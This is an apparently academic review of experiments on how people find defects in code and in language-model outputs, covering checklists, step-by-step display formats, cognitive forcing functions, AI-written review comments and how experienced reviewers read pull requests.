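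*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and only 10.2% of those who gave a view considered alphabetical file order optimal. It also reports that 63.9% were concerned or uncertain about missing bugs because of file order, but most of them were uncertain rather than concerned. Among those who followed the alphabetical order, 42 said it had affected their ability to find bugs, 337 said "maybe" and 158 said no. These answers are good evidence of what developers would like from their tools, but weak evidence of how many defects they miss. I would put more weight on the experiment, since few of its participants noticed the effect of position.

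Reviewers could start with the riskiest file, or with the last one if someone else has started with the first. Neither takes extra effort. A guided checklist might also help because it covers every method in the code, wherever it appears. However, none of these experiments tested whether a reading method reduces the effect of file position, and the guided checklist's poor results on the large changes are a reason for doubt.

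### Is it the focus or the procedure?

The experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests that checklists sometimes seem to work because they tell people what to look for, and that going through the items adds little or nothing. If so, researchers comparing checklists with unguided review have often credited the procedure with an effect that one sentence telling reviewers what to look for could have produced.

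A debugging experiment provides some evidence against this. *Explicit Programming Strategies* gave 28 developers a web game whose snake moved only diagonally and did not respond to the keyboard. Half received a step-by-step procedure for working backwards from the faulty output. The experiment had no separate focus-only group, but all the developers knew what was wrong and had 30 minutes to find the cause, so the guided and unguided groups had much the same focus. Nearly all the unguided developers worked forwards from the point where the program received input. Of the 16 people who tried this forward approach, including three from the guided group, only three found the defect and none fixed it. Nine of the 14 guided developers at least found it.

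So a procedure can make a considerable difference to people who already know what they are looking for. It is unclear how far this applies to code review, which rarely starts from a visible failure. The instructions also explained at length why each step made sense, and the guided group practised following a strategy beforehand, so its advantage may have come partly from teaching. The inspection experiments add a little support, since scenarios helped readers in Porter and colleagues' experiment and checklists did not.

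A second reply is that the task used by Braz and colleagues was too small to show a checklist's benefit. Someone who has been told to think about security can probably keep the main concerns in mind for 160 lines. A checklist should be more useful when reviewers have many things to check and enough code to read that they might forget some of them.

In a simple model, a reviewer who checks for a certain defect recognises it with probability r, and a reviewer who knows only the general focus thinks of checking for it with probability t. The focus-only group then finds the defect with probability t × r. A perfect checklist makes everyone check, so its users find the defect with probability r. If r = 0.6 and t = 0.95, the focus-only group finds it 57% of the time and the checklist group 60%, a difference too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. If t = 0.5, the rates are 30% and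 60%, so the checklist doubles detection. Braz and colleagues chose vulnerabilities that were common and well known, so t was probably high. We should therefore expect roughly the result they got, even if checklists are valuable for more obscure faults.

I find this reply reasonable, but it shows only that the question remains open. The experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, which used long changes and 22 defects, is the obvious place to look for support, but its scores were too low to support any conclusion. Hatton's analysis of 308 inspections by professionals is evidence against the reply, at least for general checklists.

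A better test would compare a checklist with a focus-only instruction, using a longer change with about ten vulnerabilities, some familiar and some obscure. Under the assumptions used earlier (a rise from 40% to 55% and a correlation of 0.2 between defects), an experiment with two defects needs about 100 people in each group, while one with ten needs about 48, only slightly more than Braz and colleagues had.

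The reply also doesn't fully explain why 22 of the 41 people with the seven-question checklist missed the log message. They had very little to remember, and two of the seven questions bore directly on the vulnerabilities. Unless most of them ignored the list, they had trouble recognising the problem (a low r), and reminding people to check doesn't help with that. A more demanding procedure might help, such as having reviewers write down every value that the program sends to the log and mark each one as public or secret. Reviewers would find it much harder to overlook "password data" if they had to write it in that list.

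Both experiments tested only checklists, which are less demanding than perspective-based reading or stepwise abstraction. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that experienced reviewers looking for well-known faults in a short piece of code get most or all of a checklist's benefit from being told which concern to look for. It doesn't show that procedure is unimportant in general.

Even this narrower claim is useful. A team that knows which faults its developers or its AI system tend to produce can name the most important one in the review request with almost no effort. This stops working when there are many concerns, because a request that lists 18 of them is a checklist again. It also requires someone to know in advance what is likely to be wrong.

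## Experiments on checking other model outputs step by step

Some experiments on checking language models' worked solutions, reports and factual answers changed the display, meaning what the reader sees and when. Others changed what the reader has to do, as a reading method does. A gain from a better display is easy to mistake for a gain from a reading method.

### Ten maths solutions in four formats

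Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 undergraduates to check ten solutions each to school maths problems. The solutions had four to seven steps. The model Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the text, but the errors came from an existing collection of labelled mistakes. Each student worked with one randomly chosen format:

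- **Plain text** showed the model's reasoning in paragraphs.
- **Stepped text** showed one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth.
- **Code-like steps** turned each step into a line that calculates a variable.
- **A graph** showed the quantities as boxes and the operations as lines joining them.

One of the problems concerns a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. The floor measures 5 feet by 10, so its area is 50 square feet. The experiment used nine types of error, and the examples here show how each might appear in this problem:

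| Error type | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 5 × 10 = 55 |
| Counting | counts 9 tiles in a row of 10 |
| Context value | copies the tile size as 8 inches |
| Contradictory step | uses 12 feet for a side that an earlier step gave as 10 |
| Missing step | never works out the length of the room |
| Hallucination | subtracts space for a bathtub that the problem doesn't mention |
| Unit conversion | treats a foot as 10 inches |
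| Operator | adds 5 and 10 |
| Formula confusion | calculates the perimeter |

Students judged whether each solution was correct. If they thought it was wrong, they also had to identify the faulty step, so a lucky guess was not enough for full marks. There was no time limit.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
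| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate with each of the three new formats than with plain text, on both measures. The accuracy of their verdicts did not differ significantly among the new formats, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper prints the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for verdicts, locations and time. At least two of these are probably copying errors, so the separate comparisons between formats are better evidence. The formats did not differ significantly within any single error type, but each student saw only one solution of each type, so these comparisons rest on about 31 judgments per format.

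### What nine wrong solutions in ten do to the score

Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one. A student who answered "wrong" every time without reading anything would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any of the four groups.

The verdicts alone therefore can't show that the new formats made people better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Suppose students with plain text catch 73.5% of the wrong solutions and accept 73.5% of the correct ones. If a new format only made them more suspicious, so that they rejected half of the correct solutions, they would catch about 90% of the wrong ones under the signal detection model described earlier. Their overall score would then be about 85.6%, which is what the graph group scored, even though they would be no better at telling the two apart.

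The results for locating the faulty step make this explanation unlikely. In the example, suspicion leads students to reject about 16 more wrong solutions per hundred. If they then guessed among at least four steps, they would locate at most about 4 more errors, but the graph group located 19 more per hundred than the plain-text group. Some suspicious students may have guessed the step better than chance, but most of the gain was probably real.

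The experiment provides much less information about false alarms. Each student judged only one correct solution, so each format's false-alarm rate is based on about 31 judgments and could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced set covering all nine error types would have required 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people. They could instead have given each student five wrong solutions and five correct ones, and varied the error types between students.

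### Was it the stepping?

The new formats all put the problem and a short summary of its key numbers in a panel beside the solution, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. The stepped text and the graph also revealed one step at a time. The code-like format had playback buttons but didn't hide the later steps, and its users did about as well as those with stepped text. So the gain probably didn't depend on hiding those steps.

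The experiment also didn't test a reading method, because none of the formats included instructions for what to do at each step. One such method could have been to work out each result before looking at the model's, which students could have done just as well with plain text. The guided checklist for code changed both the format and the method, since it highlighted one piece of code at a time and required an answer about it.

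*HoT* (2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of one feature, highlighting. In it, 63 students each judged ten solutions to maths and reading problems, with up to two minutes per solution. One group saw solutions in which the model had highlighted the facts it used, and the other saw the same text without highlights. Half the solutions in the pool were correct.

| | Plain text | With highlights |
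|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Seconds per solution | 62 | 47 |

Highlighting made people faster and more trusting. It also seems to have made them somewhat worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, since these averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.14 with highlights and 1.39 without. Rejection of wrong solutions fell by 17 points, but the size of the harm is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 30 points if the groups were about equal in size.

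*HoT* argues that highlights would still improve people's accuracy in practice because models are usually right. On these figures, that is true when more than about 75% of solutions are correct. But if 50 out of 1,000 solutions were wrong, highlights would reduce the number of correct solutions people reject from about 201 to 147, and increase the number of wrong ones they accept from about 14 to 23. That is probably a bad trade for a reviewer whose job is to catch defects.

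Zhou and colleagues cite this work as the inspiration for their own colour coding. Their formats improved detection anyway, so either other features outweighed the effect of the colours or colours do less harm when they also mark the quantities in the problem. Adding highlights to a code review tool merely because they speed up review would be risky.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

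Cognitive forcing functions change the procedure by adding a step that interrupts quick acceptance at the moment of a decision. The idea is older than language models, and examples in medicine include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI system suggested what to replace and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. There were three forcing designs. People had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, or wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, or had no AI system at all. The results for choosing which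 ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong suggestions) by 16 points, but people without any AI system still did far better on the questions where the AI system was wrong. Forcing did not significantly improve overall performance. Judging from the averages, people in the forcing groups did about 5 points worse when the AI system was right, which cancelled most of their gain when it was wrong. In code review, this would mean fewer missed defects but more objections to sound code.

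People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that acceptance and performance conflict, because the people who trusted and liked their version of the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chose its review procedure by asking reviewers which one they preferred could easily pick a less effective one.

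The three designs did not differ significantly, which is mildly surprising because deciding first seems much more demanding than waiting 30 seconds. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a cost-benefit view in which forcing changes the effort a decision takes. Making an answer easier to check also changes that effort. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. This condition is hard to meet for AI-written code, because understanding someone else's program can take nearly as long as writing one.

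### Forcing in newer trials

Later results are less encouraging. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog*, 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested cognitive forcing on text from a language model. Its 34 participants, employees of a large company, answered questions about staff benefits using a reference document and a suggested reply, which was false in half of the tasks. One group had to write their own answer first, and another had to read the document first. A third group saw the passages most similar to the suggestion highlighted in colour, which displays information rather than forcing a step. Wrong suggestions lowered answer quality from 5.8 to 4.3, and none of the three designs significantly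 reduced this harm.

This null result is weaker evidence against forcing than it looks. Participants used text from the false suggestions in only 13% of cases, compared with 92% for the accurate ones, so most had already noticed the errors. Their answers probably got worse mainly because they had to write them without help, which forcing couldn't fix. With about 11 people per design, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

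Writing an answer before seeing the model's gives little protection if the person has no confidence in their own answer. One participant initially wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the model's false reply, they submitted almost the same claim as their own.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), all 400 participants answered logic and estimation questions before they saw a language model's advice. The experiment then compared presenting the advice with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. As in the meal experiment, these changes reduced over-reliance on bad advice but generally did not make people better at deciding when to follow advice. Since everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

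*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the trial that most resembles a test of a reading method. Its 214 participants reviewed a model's plan for a writing task together with the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. One group had to pick a step and state the assumptions behind it. Another had to name the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

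People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who answered the what-if question, but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, but the prompts did not significantly change mental load.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, looking for assumptions cut the odds of an accurate judgment by more than half compared with the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But the adjusted results put all four groups in exactly the reverse order of the unadjusted results. They also reverse which plans were easier to judge, with faulty plans now easier than sound ones. The simplest explanation is that the statistical model predicted inaccurate judgments and the paper describes them as accurate. In that case, the prompt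 to look for assumptions more than halved the odds of a mistake. As published, the paper supports neither a benefit nor a harm compared with no prompt.

Any benefit could plausibly carry over to coding agents that present a plan before changing any files. A question such as "what does this step assume about the data?" takes little time and can be asked before there is any code to read. But participants only had to answer it for one step, so they could easily choose a harmless step.

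### Checking one claim at a time

A reader can also split a long answer into claims and check each one against its source. Most experiments on this have changed only the display, to make the evidence easier to reach. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) studied how people use ChatGPT's answers to factual questions. According to *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), that study found that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones, especially when the display also highlighted inconsistencies.

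Interviews in the 2025 study suggest why people benefit from opening the sources. Participants became more confident after checking them and less confident when links were broken or the sources looked poor. But they also became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer or gave them more information, neither of which is good evidence that the answer is correct.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* applied step-by-step checking to claims about data. Suppose a chatbot reports that 31.3% of mobile users in South Africa drop out between filling a cart and starting to pay. The reader can point at the number and see how the system selected those users, found that 67.3% of sessions reached the cart and 36% reached payment, and subtracted. In experiments with online participants, people who could see these steps gave wrong claims lower accuracy ratings than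 people who saw the underlying code or no explanation. They also gave correct claims higher accuracy ratings than people who saw no explanation.

This is a better pattern than in *HoT* because belief moved in the right direction for both kinds of claim. Readable steps with intermediate results also helped people more than the program that produced them, which is a useful result about code. But the outcome was a rating, so it is unclear how many wrong claims people would have stopped.

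*Attribution Gradients* (2025) placed excerpts and other evidence beside each claim in an AI answer. Participants' revisions of the claims suggested that they had taken in more information than with the ordinary display, but these revisions don't measure how many defects participants found.

The closest thing to checklist-based reading is a list of 20 error patterns in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026). The researchers derived it from 68 questions and answers about scientific papers, then tried it with ten other scientists, who judged AI answers about their own papers. The scientists noticed incorrect and incomplete answers without help, but the list appeared to help them find errors they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations.

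This result is promising, but no comparison group reread the answers without the list, so a second look alone might have revealed some of the same errors. The scientists also knew the papers better than almost anyone else could. Reviewers of AI-written code often lack that familiarity, which a list can't replace.

Checking an answer claim by claim can miss omissions. In one of the answers used to build the list, a model described the testing of a microphone array, and an expert judged the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test. A reader who checked every sentence against its source could have approved all of them. To find omissions, a reader has to ask about the whole answer, for example "which tests does this leave out?"

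### From a page of arithmetic to several files

Zhou and colleagues compare their participants to code reviewers, since both look for errors in a solution they didn't produce. The comparison works reasonably well for a mistake inside one step. But recalculating each step shows whether a maths solution is right only because the problem has one set of numbers, while a program has to work for every input. Someone who steps through `last_page` with 10 items and a page size of 4 will find every step correct and still miss the defect.

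Defects that span several files are harder still. Suppose one file stores a 15% discount as 15, and another calculates the price as `price * (1 - discount)`, which requires 0.15. Each file looks correct on its own. A display that shows one file at a time would hide half of the problem, and a link from the claim "the checkout applies discounts" to the line that applies them would lead the reader to a formula that looks correct. Checking every pair of steps is possible in a six-step solution, which has 15 pairs, but much harder in a change with 40 functions, which has 780.

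The graph seems the most promising display for finding such defects, because it shows which values depend on which. In the discount example, a line would connect the stored 15 to the formula. But Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in verdicts between the graph and the other new formats, and acknowledge that graphs can become visually complex. That would happen quickly with a large pull request.

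Cognitive forcing would also need adapting, because asking reviewers to write the code themselves before they see the AI system's version would remove most of the reason for using the system. Reviewers could commit to an answer with less work by writing down the expected results for a few inputs before opening the code, much as the tester does in perspective-based reading. None of these experiments tested this approach. It should help reviewers who know what the program is supposed to do, but it would reveal the discount defect only if one of their cases ran through both files.

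## Experiments in which an AI system guides the reviewer

When an AI system comments on a code change before a person reads it, the comments guide that person by showing them where to look and what to look for. In a survey of 2,590 practitioners, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 93% had seen comments from an AI review bot on pull requests they were reviewing. A reading method gives the reviewer instructions for all of the code, whereas these comments pick out parts of it.

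### Starting from an AI-written review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, late 2024), the main experiment, recorded more than 50 hours of review by 29 developers with professional experience. They reviewed 12 small Java or Python programs with 48 seeded issues. The programs came mostly from public code collections and not from an AI system.

Reviewers started in one of three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. Some had only the code, while others also had a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. A third group had a review that listed exactly the seeded issues. The researchers had written this review but told reviewers that an AI system had produced it.

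| | Code only | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues listed at the start | – | 8.8 | 4 |
| Listed issues that reviewers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean time (median) | 42 min (37) | 56 min (42) | 57 min (50) |
| Mean confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Distinct lines with a comment, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

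Reviewers who started from the GPT-4 review reported more issues but did not find more of the seeded ones. Tufano and colleagues summarise this as a gain in low-severity issues and none in high-severity issues. By "high-severity" they mean the seeded issues, which two outside developers rated 2.2 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.8 for the other issues that unaided reviewers found and 1.6 for the other issues that GPT-4 reported. However, the two developers' agreement was modest (a weighted kappa of 0.32), and most of the seeded issues made code harder to maintain without making it wrong. GPT-4 did miss at least one serious seeded issue, a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

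The null result is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a seeded issue with the GPT-4 review runs from half to twice the unaided odds. If unaided reviewers find 50% of the issues, reviewers with the GPT-4 review might find from 33% to 66%.

Neither kind of AI review saved time, though the differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Even the complete review gave people comments to read and check against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar result at Meta, where AI-written patches proposed fixes for reviewers' comments. Showing these patches to reviewers lengthened review by 5.5%, apparently because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. Collapsing the patches on the reviewer's screen removed the delay. The experiment measured review time but not defects.

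### Did the comments narrow the search?

Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers concentrated on the places the AI review pointed to, an effect called anchoring. Their best evidence is the share of seeded issues found. GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of these on average, and unaided reviewers found about 50%. If reviewers given a GPT-4 review had searched as thoroughly as usual, and their finds had been independent of GPT-4's, the combined share would have been 1 − (0.58 × 0.50) = 71%, but it was 50%.

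Overlap between the issues GPT-4 found and those the reviewers found seems unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with human ones on 179 pull requests, and only 10% of the human reviewers' comments had a counterpart in ChatGPT's.

Reviewers who started from the GPT-4 review commented on 23% fewer distinct lines as a group, although the number of lines per review did not differ significantly. The group difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers of the same program received the same list of GPT-4 comments. If two of them kept the same comment, its lines counted only once, so the total would have fallen even if both had searched the rest of the program as carefully as usual.

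The results for the complete review are some evidence against anchoring. Reviewers who received it kept the 4 listed issues and added 5.6 others on average. Unaided reviewers reported an average of 7.7 issues, of which about 2 were seeded, so they also found between 5 and 6 others. A short list of correct comments apparently did not stop people from looking elsewhere. Perhaps GPT-4's longer lists took up more of the reviewers' attention, but with 24 reviews per condition the difference could also be due to chance.

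*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites the main result as general evidence that AI assistance turns up more low-severity issues but no additional high-severity ones. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from one small experiment with a model that is now several generations old.

Reviewers also kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average, but people accept AI suggestions much less often on real projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that open-source projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Adopting a suggestion means changing the program, which takes more effort than keeping a comment in an experiment.

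### When the AI finds more than the reviewer

An earlier experiment at OpenAI, which used AI-written code, gave a more favourable result. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed such answers, some of them starting from a CriticGPT critique. Other contractors, who did not know the source of each review, then rated whether it missed any clear and severe problem.

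Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews were no more comprehensive than the model's own critiques. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model's critiques, though more than those of unaided contractors. Contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones. They therefore mainly filtered the model's comments, which is roughly what anchoring would produce.

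The quality of the AI helps explain why the two experiments had different results. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, so the contractors gained a great deal by accepting its list. GPT-4 listed somewhat fewer of the seeded issues than Tufano's developers found unaided, so its list had little to offer them. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread across many lines, for which a list of comments on specific places is probably least useful.

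Pointing out possible problems also helped people review outputs other than code. CriticGPT examined mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who saw its critique judged the answer substantially worse than its rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person did the same for only 6% of answers rated flawless. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers the model had already flagged.

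### Help at the start or on request

Comments shown at the start may narrow the reviewer's search, so a tool could instead wait until the reviewer asks. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of both designs at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed two pull requests of similar size. For one they received an AI-written summary and list of concerns at the start, and for the other they could ask the assistant questions while reading, a design partly motivated by Tufano's findings.

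Participants generally preferred the AI to review first, particularly for large or unfamiliar changes. Some preferred asking questions when they knew the code well. One worried that with the opening list, "maybe I could miss something else". Another expected the list to help most with colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it.

These are opinions, and the researchers interviewed and observed the participants but did not count defects, so the study cannot show which version led to better reviews. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggests that preference is a poor substitute for measuring review quality. Still, the remark about skimming suggests that an AI review that slightly narrows a careful reader's search could greatly improve the review of someone who would otherwise hardly read the code.

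### Students and a checklist that the AI follows

In a classroom study at the University of Melbourne, the AI system worked through a checklist and students read its answers. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (Oliveira, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from 80 master's students in 2023 and 26 in 2024. The prompt covered eight categories of defect, from documentation to logic. The tool commented on each category but did not supply finished code, so that students had to work out the fix themselves.

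Oliveira and colleagues report that guidance reduced over-reliance. In 2023, several teams submitted almost their whole project for AI review at once. The teachers then added size limits, clearer error messages and demonstrations of how to use the tool, and failed attempts fell from 227 in 2023 to none in 2024. But a size limit will reduce oversized submissions whether or not students have become more critical. Many attempts may also have failed for unrelated reasons, such as invalid credentials. The study had no control group, and the model changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 between the two years.

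The study's main measure of behaviour was whether anyone committed more code to a pull request after the AI review, which happened in 32% of cases in 2023 and 33% in 2024. It did not measure how many defects students found, and students might have made many of these commits anyway. In the paper's example, the AI's comments were mostly about missing documentation, but the ten commits that followed included a fix to login validation and new code for refreshing access tokens. In a survey that 16 students completed, 87% considered the AI review more productive than reviewing with classmates using spreadsheets or checklists, but this is again an opinion, mostly about convenience and speed.

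Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, tested a structured protocol on AI reviewers. In a 184-run experiment, the protocol did not outperform a one-sentence prompt. This result is about how to instruct a model and does not show whether a procedure helps people.

### Pointing at places or covering all the code

A comment makes a reviewer more likely to find the defect it points to, but may make them less likely to find others. The second effect resembles the omission errors of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in settings such as aviation.

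Whether the total rises depends on how much the AI lists. Let a be the share of defects on its list and s the share of the remaining defects that the reviewer still finds. A reviewer who accepts every correct comment finds

a + (1 − a)s

of the defects. With a = 0.42 and a total of 50%, as in Tufano's experiment, s is about 0.14. Unaided reviewers found 50%, so on this estimate guidance made people much worse at finding what the AI had missed. The estimate is rough, because it combines an average with a median and the defects GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. Keeping s at 0.14, the model gives:

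| | Unaided | AI lists 42% | AI lists 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer finds | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Two reviewers find | 75% | 57% | 85% |

(For two reviewers, the table assumes that they work independently apart from sharing the same list.)

A strong AI reviewer can therefore raise the total even if people largely stop searching for themselves. A second reader then adds very little, because both readers start from the same list. A shared critique can also pull their judgments together. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny study of scientific peer review in which four people who read the same AI-written critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

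The defects that remain are also the ones the AI system cannot detect. This matters most when the same model wrote the code, because a model that failed to handle full pages when writing `last_page` may well miss the error when reviewing it. Its comments would then direct the reviewer to other functions. With stepwise abstraction or a guided checklist, the reviewer would still examine `last_page`. But covering all the code is slow, and the guided checklist gave no clear benefit on large changes.

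A simple compromise is to read the code first and open the AI's comments afterwards. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order, and one WirelessCar participant suggested it on their own, but neither experiment tested it. If the reviewer's findings were independent of the AI's, together they would reach the 71% calculated above. This approach would take longer than either review alone, and a reviewer who knows that an AI check is coming might read less carefully.

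### AI-made checklists and reading orders

An AI system could also write a procedure for reviewing each change. It might list every changed function, starting with the riskiest, and write one question about each for the reviewer to answer. The reviewer would then cover the whole change with advice specific to the code, and would still do the active work that may make reading methods effective.

No trial in 2026 seems to have tested whether such a checklist or reading order helps people find defects. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) comes closest. It addresses the problem that a language model presents every part of a large change with the same confidence, so reviewers cannot tell where to focus. Its prototype guides them through AI-written changes to several files at three levels, but the paper leaves a comparison with free navigation to future work.

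This may not work. The short checklist that Braz and colleagues tailored to their code added no measurable benefit to a one-line instruction. Marking uncertain code may not help either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites a study in which highlighting parts of the code according to the probability the model assigned them did not change programmers' behaviour. And if the AI system chooses the questions, they can omit cases the system overlooked. The question "what happens when the list divides evenly into pages?" would expose the defect in `last_page`, but the system would ask it only if it had considered that case. Asking the same question about every function, such as what it returns at the limits of its input, would depend less on the system's judgment.

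## Observation of reviewers at work

Most experiments on code review give people code from a project they don't know and have them read it once. Reviewers at work usually know the project, can question the author, and often see several versions of the same change. Studies of their behavior help show how far the experimental results apply to reviews at work.

### How experienced reviewers read

Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced developers, most of them recommended by others as great reviewers, carry out 25 reviews from their own work queues. The developers thought aloud, and the researchers interviewed them after each review. Half of the changes had 176 changed lines or fewer, so the changes used in experiments are not unusually small. In nine of the 25 reviews, the developer had already reviewed an earlier version of the change.

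In 23 of the 25 reviews, the developer began by gathering context from sources such as the title, the description and linked discussions. In the other two, the developer already knew the context. The developers then read the code, sometimes ran it, and responded to other people's comments before reaching a decision.

The developers tended to read small changes from top to bottom, as eye-tracking experiments had also found. With larger changes, some dealt with the easy parts first, such as renamed variables and generated files. Others started with the core of the change and followed the data from there, or split the change into chunks, for example by commit. In two reviews, a developer who had worked in chunks then read the whole change to check that it was consistent.

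The developers also decided how much they needed to understand. Some reviews covered everything, some covered only one aspect or some of the files, and others were shallow. One developer relied on the automated tests when a pull request was very big. Another reviewed only part of a change because it was "impossible to fit [it] into my head".

Gonçalves and colleagues describe this behavior with a model adapted from Letovsky's account of how programmers understand code. Reviewers combine what they already know with the available information to form a mental model of the change, which has three layers: what the change should achieve, what the code does, and which pieces of code serve which goals. They then compare the actual change with the solution they expected and the one they consider ideal. For example, after reading a title about a new counter for "lazy loads" (data fetched only when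 needed), one developer correctly guessed that the code would count these for each request and log the total.

### What a set procedure would change

Experienced reviewers therefore have methods, but they choose them as they go. In an experiment with unfamiliar code, they can't use much of what they rely on at work, such as knowledge of the project and an agreement with the author about the solution. This probably hurts reviewers without a procedure more than those with one. If so, experiments overstate how much a procedure would help experts on their own projects. The NASA developers' small gains on documents from their own field are consistent with this.

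A reviewer who reads against an expectation can miss a mistake because they share it with the code's author. One developer approved a change because it was "pretty much what I expected to see". Someone reviewing `last_page` might expect a remainder and a slice from the end of the list, find both, and approve the function. A procedure could add a check that experience doesn't reliably provide, such as a required test case at the boundary. It may work best as a short step after the reviewer has understood the change, since dictating the whole reading order would interfere with how they reach that understanding.

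Experts are sometimes willing to follow instructions. In one review, the developer followed a suggestion in the pull request's description to read it commit by commit "without even thinking about it". That suggestion was specific to the change and took little effort to follow. A general list of 18 questions is harder to accept, particularly in the third round of a review, when most of the answers haven't changed.

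Gonçalves and colleagues did not measure missed defects, so we don't know how well the developers' habits worked. Coworkers may consider someone a great reviewer because their comments are helpful, even if they miss many defects. The partial and shallow reviews are where a procedure could most clearly help, because they leave code that nobody has read closely. Such reviews may become more common if AI systems produce more code than people can examine.

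### Who reviews AI-written pull requests

Some AI-written pull requests seem to get no review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, taken from the public AIDev dataset and limited to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61% of these. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

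These figures do not show that people neglect code because an AI system wrote it. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their published counts.

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Some recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| At least one person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
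| Only people reviewed | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human comments per pull request, excluding commands to agents and other tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

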